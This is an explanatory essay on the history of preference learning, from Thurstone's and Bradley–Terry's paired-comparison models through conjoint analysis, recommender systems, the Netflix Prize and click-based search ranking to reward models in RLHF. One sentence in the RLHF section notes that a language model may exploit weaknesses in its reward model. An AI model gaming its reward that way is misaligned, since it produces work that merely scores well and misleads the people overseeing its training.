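# How conjoint analysis and recommender systems shaped preference learning for AI alignment

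## How can a choice between two things be turned into a score?

Preference learning means inferring what people value from the choices they make. Psychologists gave it a mathematical form in the 1920s. Market researchers later used conjoint analysis, a family of survey experiments, to infer what each feature of a product is worth to buyers. The builders of recommender systems, the software that picks films, products or posts for each user, then inferred preferences from ratings and clicks. AI developers now use preference learning to make chatbots and other systems behave as people want, which is one part of the problem of AI alignment.

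The equation at the centre of this history lets an analyst turn a set of judgements of the form "A is better than B" into a number for each option. Several people found it independently. The mathematics in these fields looks alike, sometimes because one field borrowed from another, but two fields can also share an equation because it is easy to find.

### Thurstone's noisy impressions

A person asked on two different days which of two handwriting samples is better may give different answers. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure quality. He supposed that each sample gives the observer an impression of excellence, that this impression varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at the time. The variation often reverses the order of two samples that are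 close in quality but rarely does so when they are far apart, so the proportion of times one sample is chosen over the other indicates how far apart they are.

To get from the proportion to a distance, Thurstone gave each sample a bell-shaped (normal) distribution of impressions around a typical value S. The gap between two typical values is then

S_A − S_B = x × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

Here σ is the spread of the impressions that a sample produces, ρ is the correlation between the two impressions, and x is the number of standard deviations that a normal table gives for the observed proportion. This equation has too many unknowns to solve, because every new pair can add a new correlation. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that the impressions are uncorrelated and that every sample has the same spread. With that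 spread as the unit, the gap is 1.41 times x. If an observer prefers A 76% of the time, x is 0.71 and the two samples are one unit apart.

Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a less drastic simplification to be more useful. Nearly all the methods described below, including reward models for AI, depend on assumptions about as strong as those of Case V.

The method needs no physical quantity behind the judgements. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone pointed out that the law uses only proportions of similar judgements, with no objective standard of correctness. The method can therefore be used for opinions and values, and *The Measurement of Value* describes applying it to the relative seriousness of criminal offences. Without an objective standard, the scale is also a construction. Thurstone called it "at best an artificial construct", spaced so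 that the fluctuations are normally distributed.

### Roast pork, not chess

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model with simpler algebra. Each option has a positive "worth" π, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is π_A / (π_A + π_B). If we write each worth as the exponential of a score r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. The curve flattens, so a third point of difference adds only 7 percentage points.

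Bradley and Terry were working on food when they developed their model. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced interest in the method to sensory testing, where people judge taste or smell and tire quickly if they must hold many samples in mind. In the 1952 paper's worked example, two judges taste roast pork from hogs fed three different diets. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, written at an agricultural experiment station in Virginia, gives another reason to compare samples instead of scoring them. Tasters who give marks use different parts of the scale, and a sample's mark shifts when a better one is added. Bradley quoted two food researchers who called the numerical scale a "rubber yardstick".

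The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley-Terry model in 1928, for chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). In a 1982 chapter, Bradley wrote that Zermelo had the model first and that Lester Ford also proposed it independently in 1957.

The link with Thurstone is closer. Following a suggestion from the statistician R. A. Fisher, Bradley showed in the 1953 paper that replacing the normal curve in Thurstone's model with a bell curve of slightly different shape gives the Bradley–Terry formula. The choice between the two models hardly matters in practice, since Hamilton and colleagues report that they usually give very similar fits.

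### Luce's axiom and McFadden's derivation

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from a rule about how choices change when the menu changes. Suppose people choosing among three dishes pick them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Luce's choice axiom says that if the third dish is removed, its share goes to the other two in proportion to their existing shares, giving them 62.5% and 37.5%. The odds between the first two dishes stay at five to three. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that adding or removing other options does not change the odds between two options. Luce proved that if choices obey the axiom, each option has a fixed worth, and its chance of being chosen is its worth divided by the total worth of all the available options. When there are only two options, this formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

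Economists treat the score as a utility. The economist Daniel McFadden (1972) developed what is now the standard random utility model in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper published in final form in 1974. In this model, a person perceives in each option a fixed utility r plus a random amount ε, and picks the option with the highest total. The model assumes that ε follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve under which the chance that ε falls below z is exp(−exp(−z)).

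The rest is a short calculation. Write d for r_A − r_B. Option A wins when ε_B is smaller than ε_A + d. For a given value z of ε_A, the chance of that is exp(−exp(−(z + d))). Averaging over all values of z, with the substitution t = exp(−z), leaves

P(A preferred to B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

which is the same formula once more. With more than two options, the same method gives Luce's rule, with exp(r) as the worth. Economists call this the logit model.

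Hamilton and colleagues list statisticians who had noticed the connection with this kind of noise by 1967, before McFadden did. McFadden's contribution was to make the utilities depend on measurable attributes of the options, such as cost and waiting time, so that the model could be used to predict choices involving an option nobody had yet tried. In a 2002 essay for Access Magazine, McFadden named Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak as sources.

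The essay also recounts a good test. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden added that the team was right partly for the wrong reasons, since it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus.

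### Fitting the scores

Nobody observes the scores. An analyst has to find the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. The usual way is to minimise the logistic loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the judge actually made:

loss = −log P(winner preferred to loser) = log(1 + exp(−(r_winner − r_loser)))

| r_A − r_B | Chance that the judge picks A | Loss if the judge picks A | Loss if the judge picks B |
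| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

A confident wrong prediction costs far more than a confident right one saves.

Suppose there are three options and four comparisons, in which A beats B twice, B beats C once, and C beats A once. Every score starts at zero, so the model gives each outcome a probability of 50%. One step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1, raises the winner's score in each comparison by one minus the probability the model gave that win, and lowers the loser's score by the same amount. Each adjustment is 0.5 in this first step, so A gains 0.5 twice and loses it once, B loses 0.5 twice and gains it once, and C gains and loses it once. The new scores are 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 0 for C, and the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64. The next step moves A and B slightly closer together, and the scores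 settle at about 0.42, −0.42 and 0. At that point, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

The Elo rating system in chess uses the same procedure. A player who wins gains points in proportion to how unlikely the win was, and the opponent loses the same number. The Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) describes Elo ratings as this kind of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry model, with one update per game. Only the units differ, with one point of r equal to about 174 Elo points.

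The scores let us estimate the result of a comparison that nobody made. In a 1982 chapter, Bradley analysed 372 comparisons among four versions of a food product. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 trials, and the fitted model predicts 116. They never compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but they compared both with versions 1 and 2. From those results, the model gives versions 3 and 4 worths of 0.229 and 0.143, which imply that version 3 would win about 62% of the time.

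Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the differences, and therefore none of the probabilities, so no amount of further data would reveal the change. By convention, analysts fix one option at zero or make the scores add up to a set total. The formula also measures each difference relative to the noise in the judgments, so a gap of 2 may mean that A is much better than B, or that A is slightly better and the judges are very consistent.

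Some data sets have no finite solution. If one option wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so the score grows without limit. A finite solution requires that, for every way of splitting the options into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

### From scores to reward models

A company training a chatbot cannot keep a separate score for every possible answer. Most answers appear in only one or two comparisons, and nobody has yet written the answers that matter. So developers train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model already trained on large amounts of text and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a number.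 Annotators, people paid to judge outputs, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the logistic loss above, where r is now a function of the text.

In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the features that the network has extracted from the text (4,096 of them in one common 7-billion-parameter model), and fitting the weights amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. This is closer to McFadden's model, which scores an option by its attributes, than to Bradley and Terry's, which gives each cut of pork its own separate worth. In *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Sanmi Koyejo writes that "utility" in choice models corresponds to "reward" in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

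Training the reward model is the second of three stages in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers written by people. They then train the reward model on comparisons. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, uses the same formula to fit the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

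Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt doesn't affect the fit. It doesn't affect the final stage either, since every answer to the prompt gains equally. So a score of 3 on a cooking question and a score of 1 on a legal one do not, by themselves, show that the cooking answer is better. Doubling every score, however, does change the final stage, in the same way as halving the penalty.

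### What the formula assumes

The model puts every option on a single scale. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, state that this requires preferences to be complete, so that any two options can be compared, and free of cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The four comparisons above did contain a cycle, which the model can attribute only to chance. Its fitted scores give C a 40% chance of beating A, although C won the only comparison between them. A single scale also means that the strength of some preferences determines the strength of others. If judges favour A over B by two to one and B over C by three to one, the model implies that they favour A over C by six to one. Bradley found that the model usually fitted food and consumer tests well. When it did not, one or more of the products often had some characteristic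 that the others lacked.

The noise must be independent across options and equally large for each. Thurstone had already seen that independence might fail, since an observer in a generous mood rates both handwriting samples higher, and an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse. Equal noise is also doubtful when some options are harder to judge than others. If annotators cannot follow two answers to a hard technical question, they will split almost evenly between them, and the model will give the answers similar scores even if one is badly wrong.

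Fitting the model assumes that preferences stay the same during data collection, so that each judgement is an independent draw from fixed probabilities. Bradley warned that a tired taster's judgements may not meet this assumption. Fitting one set of scores to many people's judgements also assumes that those people share the same scores. Thurstone thought it safe to treat a group like a single observer unless it was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". The two pork judges were split in this way, with the first diet winning one of its ten comparisons with one judge and seven of ten with the other. Koyejo notes that most machine learning applications still pool judgements from different people.

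IIA starts to matter when a developer takes scores learned from pairs, where there are no other options, and uses them to predict what people would choose from a longer list. The odds between any two answers then have to stay the same whatever else is on the list. People break that rule in predictable ways, most clearly when two of the options are near-copies of each other.

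## How did market researchers measure what buyers value?

A single score for each product can predict which one a buyer will choose, but it doesn't show the manufacturer what to change. If people prefer one laptop to another, the reason might be its price, battery or weight. Conjoint analysis splits the score into a value for each feature. Respondents judge whole products, and the analyst infers how much each feature contributed to their judgements. In *A short history of conjoint analysis*, Orme calls this a "back-door" approach. It assumes that people cannot reliably say how they weigh separate features, but can say which products they like. Orme was a vice president of Sawtooth Software, a company that sells programs for conjoint analysis.

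### From a theorem to a marketing tool

Conjoint analysis began in measurement theory. Preferences can't be measured by laying units end to end, as lengths can. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce, the psychologist who proposed the choice axiom, and the statistician John Tukey showed that a ranking can be enough to measure them. Suppose a person ranks every combination of several prices and several battery lives. If the ranking meets certain conditions, one can assign a number to each price and each battery life so that adding the two numbers for each combination reproduces the ranking. One condition is that a person who prefers a longer battery life at one price must prefer it at every price. Luce and Tukey called this conjoint measurement.

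Real rankings contain mistakes, so researchers needed a method that would find the numbers that fit a ranking best, even when none fit it perfectly. Joseph Kruskal of Bell Laboratories designed one in 1965, which became a computer program called Monanova. Paul Green, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, began experimenting with the program in the late 1960s, according to *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001). Green's group had been drawing maps that placed similar brands close together. The maps described a market well, but a manufacturer could not easily turn a position on a map into a physical change to a product. Conjoint analysis avoids this problem by starting from features that the manufacturer controls.

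Green and Vithala Rao published the first marketing journal article on the method in 1971. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), Green described it as a first attempt to explore what the technique could do for marketing. Practitioners soon dropped part of the original theory. They found they could ask for ratings instead of rankings and analyse them with ordinary regression, which according to Orme gave slightly better data.

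### Four laptops

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know how a buyer values three attributes of a laptop, each with two levels, which makes eight possible laptops. The buyer sees only four of them and rates each from 0 to 100. The ratings here are invented.

| Card | Price | Battery life | Weight | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $600 | 16 hours | 2 kg | 70 |
| 2 | $600 | 8 hours | 1 kg | 60 |
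| 3 | $900 | 16 hours | 1 kg | 50 |
| 4 | $900 | 8 hours | 2 kg | 20 |

The two $600 laptops have an average rating of 65 and the two $900 laptops an average of 35, so the lower price adds 30 points. The 16-hour laptops average 60 and the 8-hour ones 40, so the longer battery life adds 20. The light laptops average 55 and the heavy ones 45, so the lower weight adds 10. These contributions are the part-worths. By convention, the worst level of each attribute has a part-worth of zero, so the baseline is 20, the rating of card 4, which has the worst level of every attribute.

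The analyst can now estimate ratings for laptops that the buyer never saw. A light $600 laptop with a 16-hour battery should get 20 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 80. The analyst can also convert part-worths into dollars. A $300 saving adds 30 points, so each point is worth $10, and this buyer should be willing to pay about $200 for the longer battery life.

The averages work because the four cards form a balanced design. Each price appears once with each battery life and once with each weight, so the effects of battery and weight cancel out when the analyst compares the two prices. Products in shops are rarely balanced this way. If every light laptop on sale also had a long battery life, an analyst could not tell from sales figures which of the two features buyers were paying for. Researchers therefore invent products whose attributes vary independently. The chatbot answers that annotators compare are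 not balanced by default, so a longer answer may also be more polite and contain more facts.

Showing four cards instead of eight can mislead researchers, because the arithmetic assumes that a product's value is the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose the buyer doesn't care about weight at all, but gives 20 extra points to a laptop that is both cheap and long-lasting. The four ratings become 90, 50, 40 and 20, and the same calculation now implies that the buyer prefers the heavier laptop by 10 points. Researchers couldn't detect the mistake from the four ratings, since four numbers (a baseline and three part-worths) can always reproduce them exactly. Orme calls simple addition one of the method's "heroic assumptions", but adds that the method tends to work well in practice.

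### 186,624 credit cards

Balanced designs save far more effort in larger studies. Green and colleagues describe a study for credit-card suppliers with 12 attributes, including the annual fee, the cash rebate, baggage insurance and admission to airport clubs. Each attribute had two to six levels, 35 in all, which allowed 186,624 different cards. The researchers needed only 64 of them to estimate every part-worth without mixing up the effects of different attributes. They showed each respondent eight of the 64 and asked how likely they were to sign up for each, on a scale from 0 to 100.

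Eight ratings are too few to work out one person's preferences, because there are 23 part-worths and a baseline to estimate even with one level of each attribute fixed at zero. The study therefore used a hybrid method, in which respondents also said directly how desirable they found each level and how important each attribute was to them.

Asking buyers directly is a survey method that marketers call self-explicated. It is quick and can cover many attributes, but it relies on people knowing how much each attribute matters to them, which Orme says they can't reliably report. The hybrid method is a compromise that, as Green and colleagues explain, takes the values of levels within an attribute mostly from the direct answers and uses ratings of whole products mainly to correct how much each attribute counts. The full-profile method, in which each respondent rates a complete set of cards, doesn't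 need the direct answers, but Orme reports that it worked well only up to about six attributes.

Richard Johnson, a researcher at the firm Market Facts, had run into this limit before 1970. A client wanted to study a product with 28 features, each with about five levels. Johnson gave respondents tables that crossed two attributes at a time and asked them to rank the cells. People struggled with so many tables, so Johnson later had a computer conduct the interview and pick the most relevant questions. This became adaptive conjoint analysis. Respondents first rate the levels directly. They then see pairs of products described by only two or three attributes and say which they prefer and how strongly. The computer chooses each pair based on earlier answers.

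In 1985, Johnson's company, Sawtooth Software, released the program, and a rival, Bretton-Clark, released one for full-profile surveys. Both came to include a market simulator, which adds up each respondent's part-worths for every competing product, assumes that the respondent buys the one with the highest total, and reports the resulting market shares. A manager could change a feature and immediately see a new forecast. Orme recalls critics who said that selling such software to the public was like "giving dynamite to babies".

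Most of the successes Green and colleagues report come from studies they or their associates ran. The largest helped Marriott design its Courtyard hotels in the early 1980s. It covered some 50 attributes and 160 levels, and used experimental rooms whose furnishings the researchers varied systematically. Marriott followed nearly all the recommendations and had more than 300 Courtyards by 1990. This growth is hard to interpret as evidence for the method, because nobody built the hotels a different survey would have recommended. A study of E-ZPass, the electronic toll system in New York and New Jersey, is a better test because it produced a forecast that could be checked. Analysts surveyed more than 3,000 people in 1992 and predicted that 49% of drivers would eventually use the tag. Seven years later, 44% of drivers were using it.

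### From ratings to choices

In choice-based conjoint analysis, each question presents a choice set of two or more products, and the respondent picks one, as a shopper would, instead of rating each product out of 100. Marketers took the statistical method from Daniel McFadden's 1974 paper on the logit model. In 1983, Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth showed how to combine that model with balanced designs, so that researchers could plan choice sets as carefully as they had planned the cards that respondents rated.

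The utility in the logit formula is now the sum of the part-worths. If the better price, battery life and weight are worth 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 on the logit scale, card 1 scores 2.5 and card 3 scores 1.5. The difference of 1 gives card 1 a 73% chance of being chosen over card 3. When buyers choose between two products, estimating the part-worths is the same calculation as fitting the simplest reward model, except that a marketer lists the attributes in advance.

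That resemblance does not show that AI researchers learned the formula from marketers, who had borrowed it themselves. Orme writes that marketing research has "rarely been the genesis for new statistical models", and conjoint analysis drew first on mathematical psychology and later on economics.

Choosing feels more natural than rating, and changing the question format can change the answers. But a choice provides less information than a rating, because respondents read about several products and tell the analyst only which one they like best. Early users of the choice-based method had too few answers to estimate each person's part-worths, so they pooled everyone's choices, which brought back the problem of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Orme attributes the method's later success to commercial software, which Sawtooth released in 1993, and to hierarchical Bayes, a technique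 that fills gaps in one person's answers using everyone else's. By the end of the 1990s, choice-based surveys had overtaken Johnson's adaptive method as the most widely used form of conjoint analysis.

### Choosing the next question

Each answer reveals so little that choosing the right questions can improve a survey a lot. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) describes the polyhedral method, which adapts the questions to each respondent as the survey proceeds.

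In the laptop example, suppose the longer battery life and the lower weight are each worth between $0 and $400 to a buyer. The possible values form a square, with the value of the battery life along the bottom and the value of the lower weight up the side. Each point in the square is one possible set of preferences. The first question offers a heavy laptop with a 16-hour battery and a light one with an 8-hour battery, at the same price. If the buyer picks the heavy one, the longer battery life must be worth more to them than the lower weight, which rules out the half of the square above the diagonal.

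The next question should rule out about half of the remaining triangle, whichever way the buyer answers. Offering the longer battery for an extra $280 does this. If the buyer accepts, the battery is worth between $280 and $400 to them, but lightness could still be worth almost anything in the original range. The remaining region is tall and narrow. Another question about the battery would only make it narrower, so the survey should next offer the lighter laptop for an extra $170. After three answers, only about an eighth of the square remains.

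Real surveys have many more part-worths, so the region is a polyhedron, a flat-sided solid, in many dimensions. Finding its longest line would take too long while a respondent waits, so the algorithm approximates the region with an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval, and finds the two points where the ellipsoid's longest axis meets the region's boundary. These points represent two buyers who would have given the same answers so far but have very different preferences. For each buyer, the algorithm finds an attractive product, chosen so that someone at the centre of the region would like both products about equally. The respondent's choice between them then shows which half of the region to keep.

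Toubia and colleagues tested the method on simulated respondents, who each answered 16 questions with four products per question. When answers were accurate, the polyhedral questions matched or beat every alternative. For accurate respondents with similar tastes, using hierarchical Bayes estimation, the typical error was 0.42 times the size of an average part-worth, against 0.69 for a fixed balanced questionnaire. Questions chosen at random reduced the error to 0.45, so most of the improvement did not require an adaptive algorithm. When answers were noisy and tastes were similar, the fixed questionnaire did better than the polyhedral one, with an error of 0.96 against 1.03.

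The researchers also used the method to help a business school redesign its executive courses. The 354 respondents each answered 12 questions, and 95% of those who started this part of the survey finished it. This showed that the method was practical, but not that polyhedral questions worked better than other kinds, since every respondent received polyhedral ones.

### Machine learning enters marketing

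If a buyer who cares more about weight clicks on the wrong laptop in the first question, the method discards the correct half of the square, and every later question searches the wrong half. In *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* (2008), Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues pointed out that after one such error the estimate can never reach the buyer's true part-worths. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) had already acknowledged that polyhedral choice questions improved accuracy only when response errors were low.

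Abernethy and colleagues replaced the cuts with penalties. After n answers, their method chooses the vector of part-worths w that minimises

Σ (1 − (x_chosen − x_rejected) · w)² + λ‖w‖²

where each x lists a product's attributes and λ is 1/n. The first term penalises part-worths that fit the choices badly. The second penalises large part-worths, so that a few odd answers cannot push the estimates to extremes. Under this rule a mistaken click raises the penalty on the true part-worths but does not exclude them, and later answers can outweigh it. The next question probes the direction in which the total penalty changes least, since that is where the answers so far have been least informative.

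In an online experiment, 500 people chose between digital cameras, with 125 people assigned to each of four types of questionnaire. The researchers then tried to predict further choices and rankings by the same people. The new questionnaire did best in eight of 12 comparisons. Its lead was often too small to be statistically significant, but none of the other three was significantly better in any comparison.

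In 2005, Theodoros Evgeniou and two colleagues brought a related tool to conjoint analysis, the support vector machine, which was then among the most popular methods in machine learning. As Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser explain in *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*, it also balances fit against the size of the part-worths, but it measures fit differently. The penalty is zero if the chosen product scores at least one point more than the rejected one. Otherwise, it is one minus the difference in their scores. Logistic loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the difference grows beyond one point.

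In these papers, marketing borrowed from machine learning, rather than the reverse. Abernethy and colleagues drew on the statistics of experimental design to choose their questions. They noted that active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program selects the examples for people to label, already used some of the same principles. One is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict.

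Before the first answer, an adaptive survey has no information about the respondent. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use a language model to fill this gap. Because part-worths have no natural unit, the researchers ask the language model for a more concrete quantity, such as how much a Swiss commuter would pay to save an hour of travel. They convert the reply into a starting estimate for the logit model and revise it as the person makes choices.

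They tested the approach on seven sets of real choices, and it predicted people's choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed starting point. One set came from an older conjoint study in which bank customers chose between pairs of credit cards. The uninformed starting point predicted 51% of those choices correctly, and the language model's estimates predicted 63%. A hierarchical Bayes model fitted to other customers of the bank reached 75%. Giving the language model the customer's age, gender and income did not help, since its estimates were right 66% of the time without them.

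On most of the seven sets, a description of the task alone helped almost as much as one that included details about the person, so the language model was mainly supplying general knowledge about how people make such decisions. Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated that a company would have to survey between about six and 40 people to do as well, depending on the data set. They compared the methods by the probabilities each gave to the actual choices.

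## How did search engines and recommenders learn from what people did?

Researchers running a conjoint survey have to recruit people and take up their time. A website with millions of visitors can collect evidence more easily, because its visitors click links, buy things and watch films anyway. Early recommender systems relied on users' ratings, but later ones relied more on recorded behaviour. The builders of recommenders and search engines also began to treat this behaviour as a set of comparisons, and so returned to the logistic formula of the Bradley–Terry model.

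### Filling in a table of ratings

By 1994 Usenet, a network of public discussion boards, carried about 100 megabytes of new text a day, far more than anyone could read. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described a system that let readers rate articles from 1 to 5 and predicted how much they would like those they hadn't read. Its predictions relied on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again, and didn't use the text of the articles. This approach is called collaborative filtering.

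The ratings form a table with a column for each reader and a row for each article. Most of the cells are empty, and making a prediction means filling one in. GroupLens calculated the correlation, from −1 to 1, between a reader's past ratings and each other reader's, and used it to weight the other reader's rating of the article. A high rating from someone who usually disagreed with the reader therefore lowered the prediction. The method also handled readers who used different parts of the scale, a problem that had arisen with Bradley's food tasters. If one reader gave only 3s to 5s, and another with the same tastes gave only 1s to 3s, a 5 from the first led to a prediction of 3 for the second.

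Getting enough ratings was harder. Four people in a pilot test dropped a busy film discussion group because none of them was willing to read even a quarter of each day's articles. Resnick and colleagues pointed out that everyone has a reason to wait for others to rate first. Their software recorded how many seconds a reader spent on each article, but did not yet use these reading times in its predictions. Miller, Riedl and Konstan later tested an improved version for seven weeks with 250 users and more than 20,000 articles.

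Matrix factorisation fills in the table differently. It describes each person and each item with a few numbers and predicts ratings by multiplying them. Suppose three people have rated three films:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Cal | 4 | 2 | ? |

One number for each film and each person is enough to match all eight known ratings. The films get 2, −2 and 1, and Ana, Ben and Cal get 1, −1 and 0.5. Each predicted rating is 3 plus the person's number times the film's number, so Cal's predicted rating for Film 3 is 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. Cal's number is half of Ana's, which means Cal likes and dislikes the same films as Ana, but half as strongly.

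A program finds these numbers by correcting its errors. Suppose it already has the films' numbers, starts Cal at 0 and uses a step size of 0.1. It predicts 3 for Film 1, which is one star too low, so it raises Cal's number by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. It now predicts 2.6 for Film 2, which is 0.6 too high, and the same rule raises Cal's number by another 0.12, to 0.32. Further passes bring Cal's number close to 0.5. In practice, the program adjusts the films' numbers at the same time.

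Real systems use perhaps 20 to 100 numbers for each person and item, and first account for generous raters and popular films. In an example from Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a critical viewer called Joe gives 0.3 less than average. The first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.9. The full prediction is

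rating = μ + b_film + b_person + q · p

where μ is the overall average, the two b terms are these adjustments, and q · p multiplies the film's numbers by the person's, one by one, and adds up the results. The program minimises the squared errors on the known ratings, plus a penalty on large values like the one Abernethy and colleagues used in their camera survey.

The person's numbers work much like part-worths, and the film's numbers like the attributes of a laptop, except that the program infers the attributes from the ratings. When Koren and colleagues mapped films by their first two numbers, one axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the other from formulaic hits to quirky independent films. The program can't infer numbers for a new film that has no ratings, while a conjoint analyst can estimate the value of a laptop that nobody has seen.

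### The Netflix Prize

Matrix factorisation became famous through a competition. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to the first team to predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released more than 100 million ratings of over 17,000 films by about 500,000 anonymous customers. Netflix measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, expressed in stars. *Netflix Recommendations* (Amatriain and Basilico, 2012) reports that Netflix's system scored 0.9525 and the target was 0.8572.

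After a year, a team that included Koren, Bell and Volinsky had improved on Netflix's system by 8.43%. Their entry combined 107 algorithms and took more than 2,000 hours of work. In July 2009, after two more years and a series of mergers between teams, the merged team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, reached an improvement of 10.06%. This reduced the typical error by about a tenth of a star, to 0.8567 stars. A rival alliance of dozens of teams got the same final score but, as Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) reported, lost because it submitted its entry minutes later.

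Netflix never deployed the winning system. Amatriain explained in *Big & Personal* (2013) that the company tested some of the new methods and found that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. It did adopt two algorithms from the first year's entry, matrix factorisation and restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network. Matrix factorisation alone scored 0.8914, and a simple blend of the two scored 0.88, about three-quarters of the way from Netflix's old score to the winning one. Engineers had to adapt the algorithms to handle more than 5 billion ratings and to take in new ones as they arrived.

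People do not always give the same film the same rating, which limits how accurately any system can predict ratings. Amatriain noted that this limit was fairly close to the prize target. People's standards also change over time, so someone who used to give an average film four stars may now give it three. Koren and colleagues found that allowing for such changes made their predictions noticeably more accurate.

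By then Netflix had less need to predict ratings. When it mailed DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched the film. Streaming, which began in 2007, let the company record what each member watched, when and on which device, and which recommendations they passed over. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that Netflix still used the prize algorithms to predict star ratings but no longer focused on ratings.

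Netflix's research also suggested that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of browsing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, so which titles come first matters most. A system can predict ratings accurately on average and still put the best few titles in the wrong order. It can also rank every title correctly while overestimating every rating by a full star.

### Clicks as comparisons

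To learn better rankings, search engine builders usually needed experts to judge which pages were relevant to each query. This was slow and expensive. Clicks cost almost nothing to collect, but they are hard to interpret. One earlier study of a university search engine compared three ranking methods whose results people judged to differ substantially in quality. The average position of the links that users clicked was nearly the same for all three, between 6.0 and 6.3, because people click the most promising links they see, even if those links are poor.

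Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), therefore treated a click as a comparison between the clicked result and the skipped results above it. Suppose a user reads from the top down and clicks the first, third and seventh results. The clicks suggest that the user preferred the third result to the second, and the seventh to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. The click on the first result gives no preference because nothing was above it, and the clicks give no preference involving the eighth because the user may never have looked at it. Comparing a clicked result only with those above it makes some allowance for people's habit of clicking near the top, but does not remove the bias.

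Joachims gave each page a score r, a weighted sum of features such as how well its title matched the query and whether Google listed it in the top ten. The ideal weights would put as many of the observed pairs as possible in the right order, but no known method can find them quickly for large problems. The ranking support vector machine instead chooses the weights w that minimise

½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − (r_clicked − r_skipped))

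where C sets how much the errors count against the size of the weights. The second term is the same kind of penalty that Evgeniou and two colleagues brought to conjoint analysis three years later.

To test the method, Joachims built a search engine called Striver, which collected results from five others and reordered them. About 20 researchers and students in an artificial intelligence group at the University of Dortmund used it for their ordinary searches. After three weeks, Striver had recorded 260 queries with at least one click, and the method learned its weights from those.

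Striver then tested whether the new ranking was better, again using only clicks. It merged the new ranking with a rival's so that, however far down a user read, they had seen almost the same number of links from the top of each. The merged list did not show which ranking each link came from, so users had no reason to favour either except the links themselves. This technique is now called interleaving.

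| Rival ranking | Queries with more clicks on the learned ranking | Queries with more clicks on the rival | Ties or no clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 29 | 13 | 46 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| Simple merger of the five engines | 21 | 9 | 22 |

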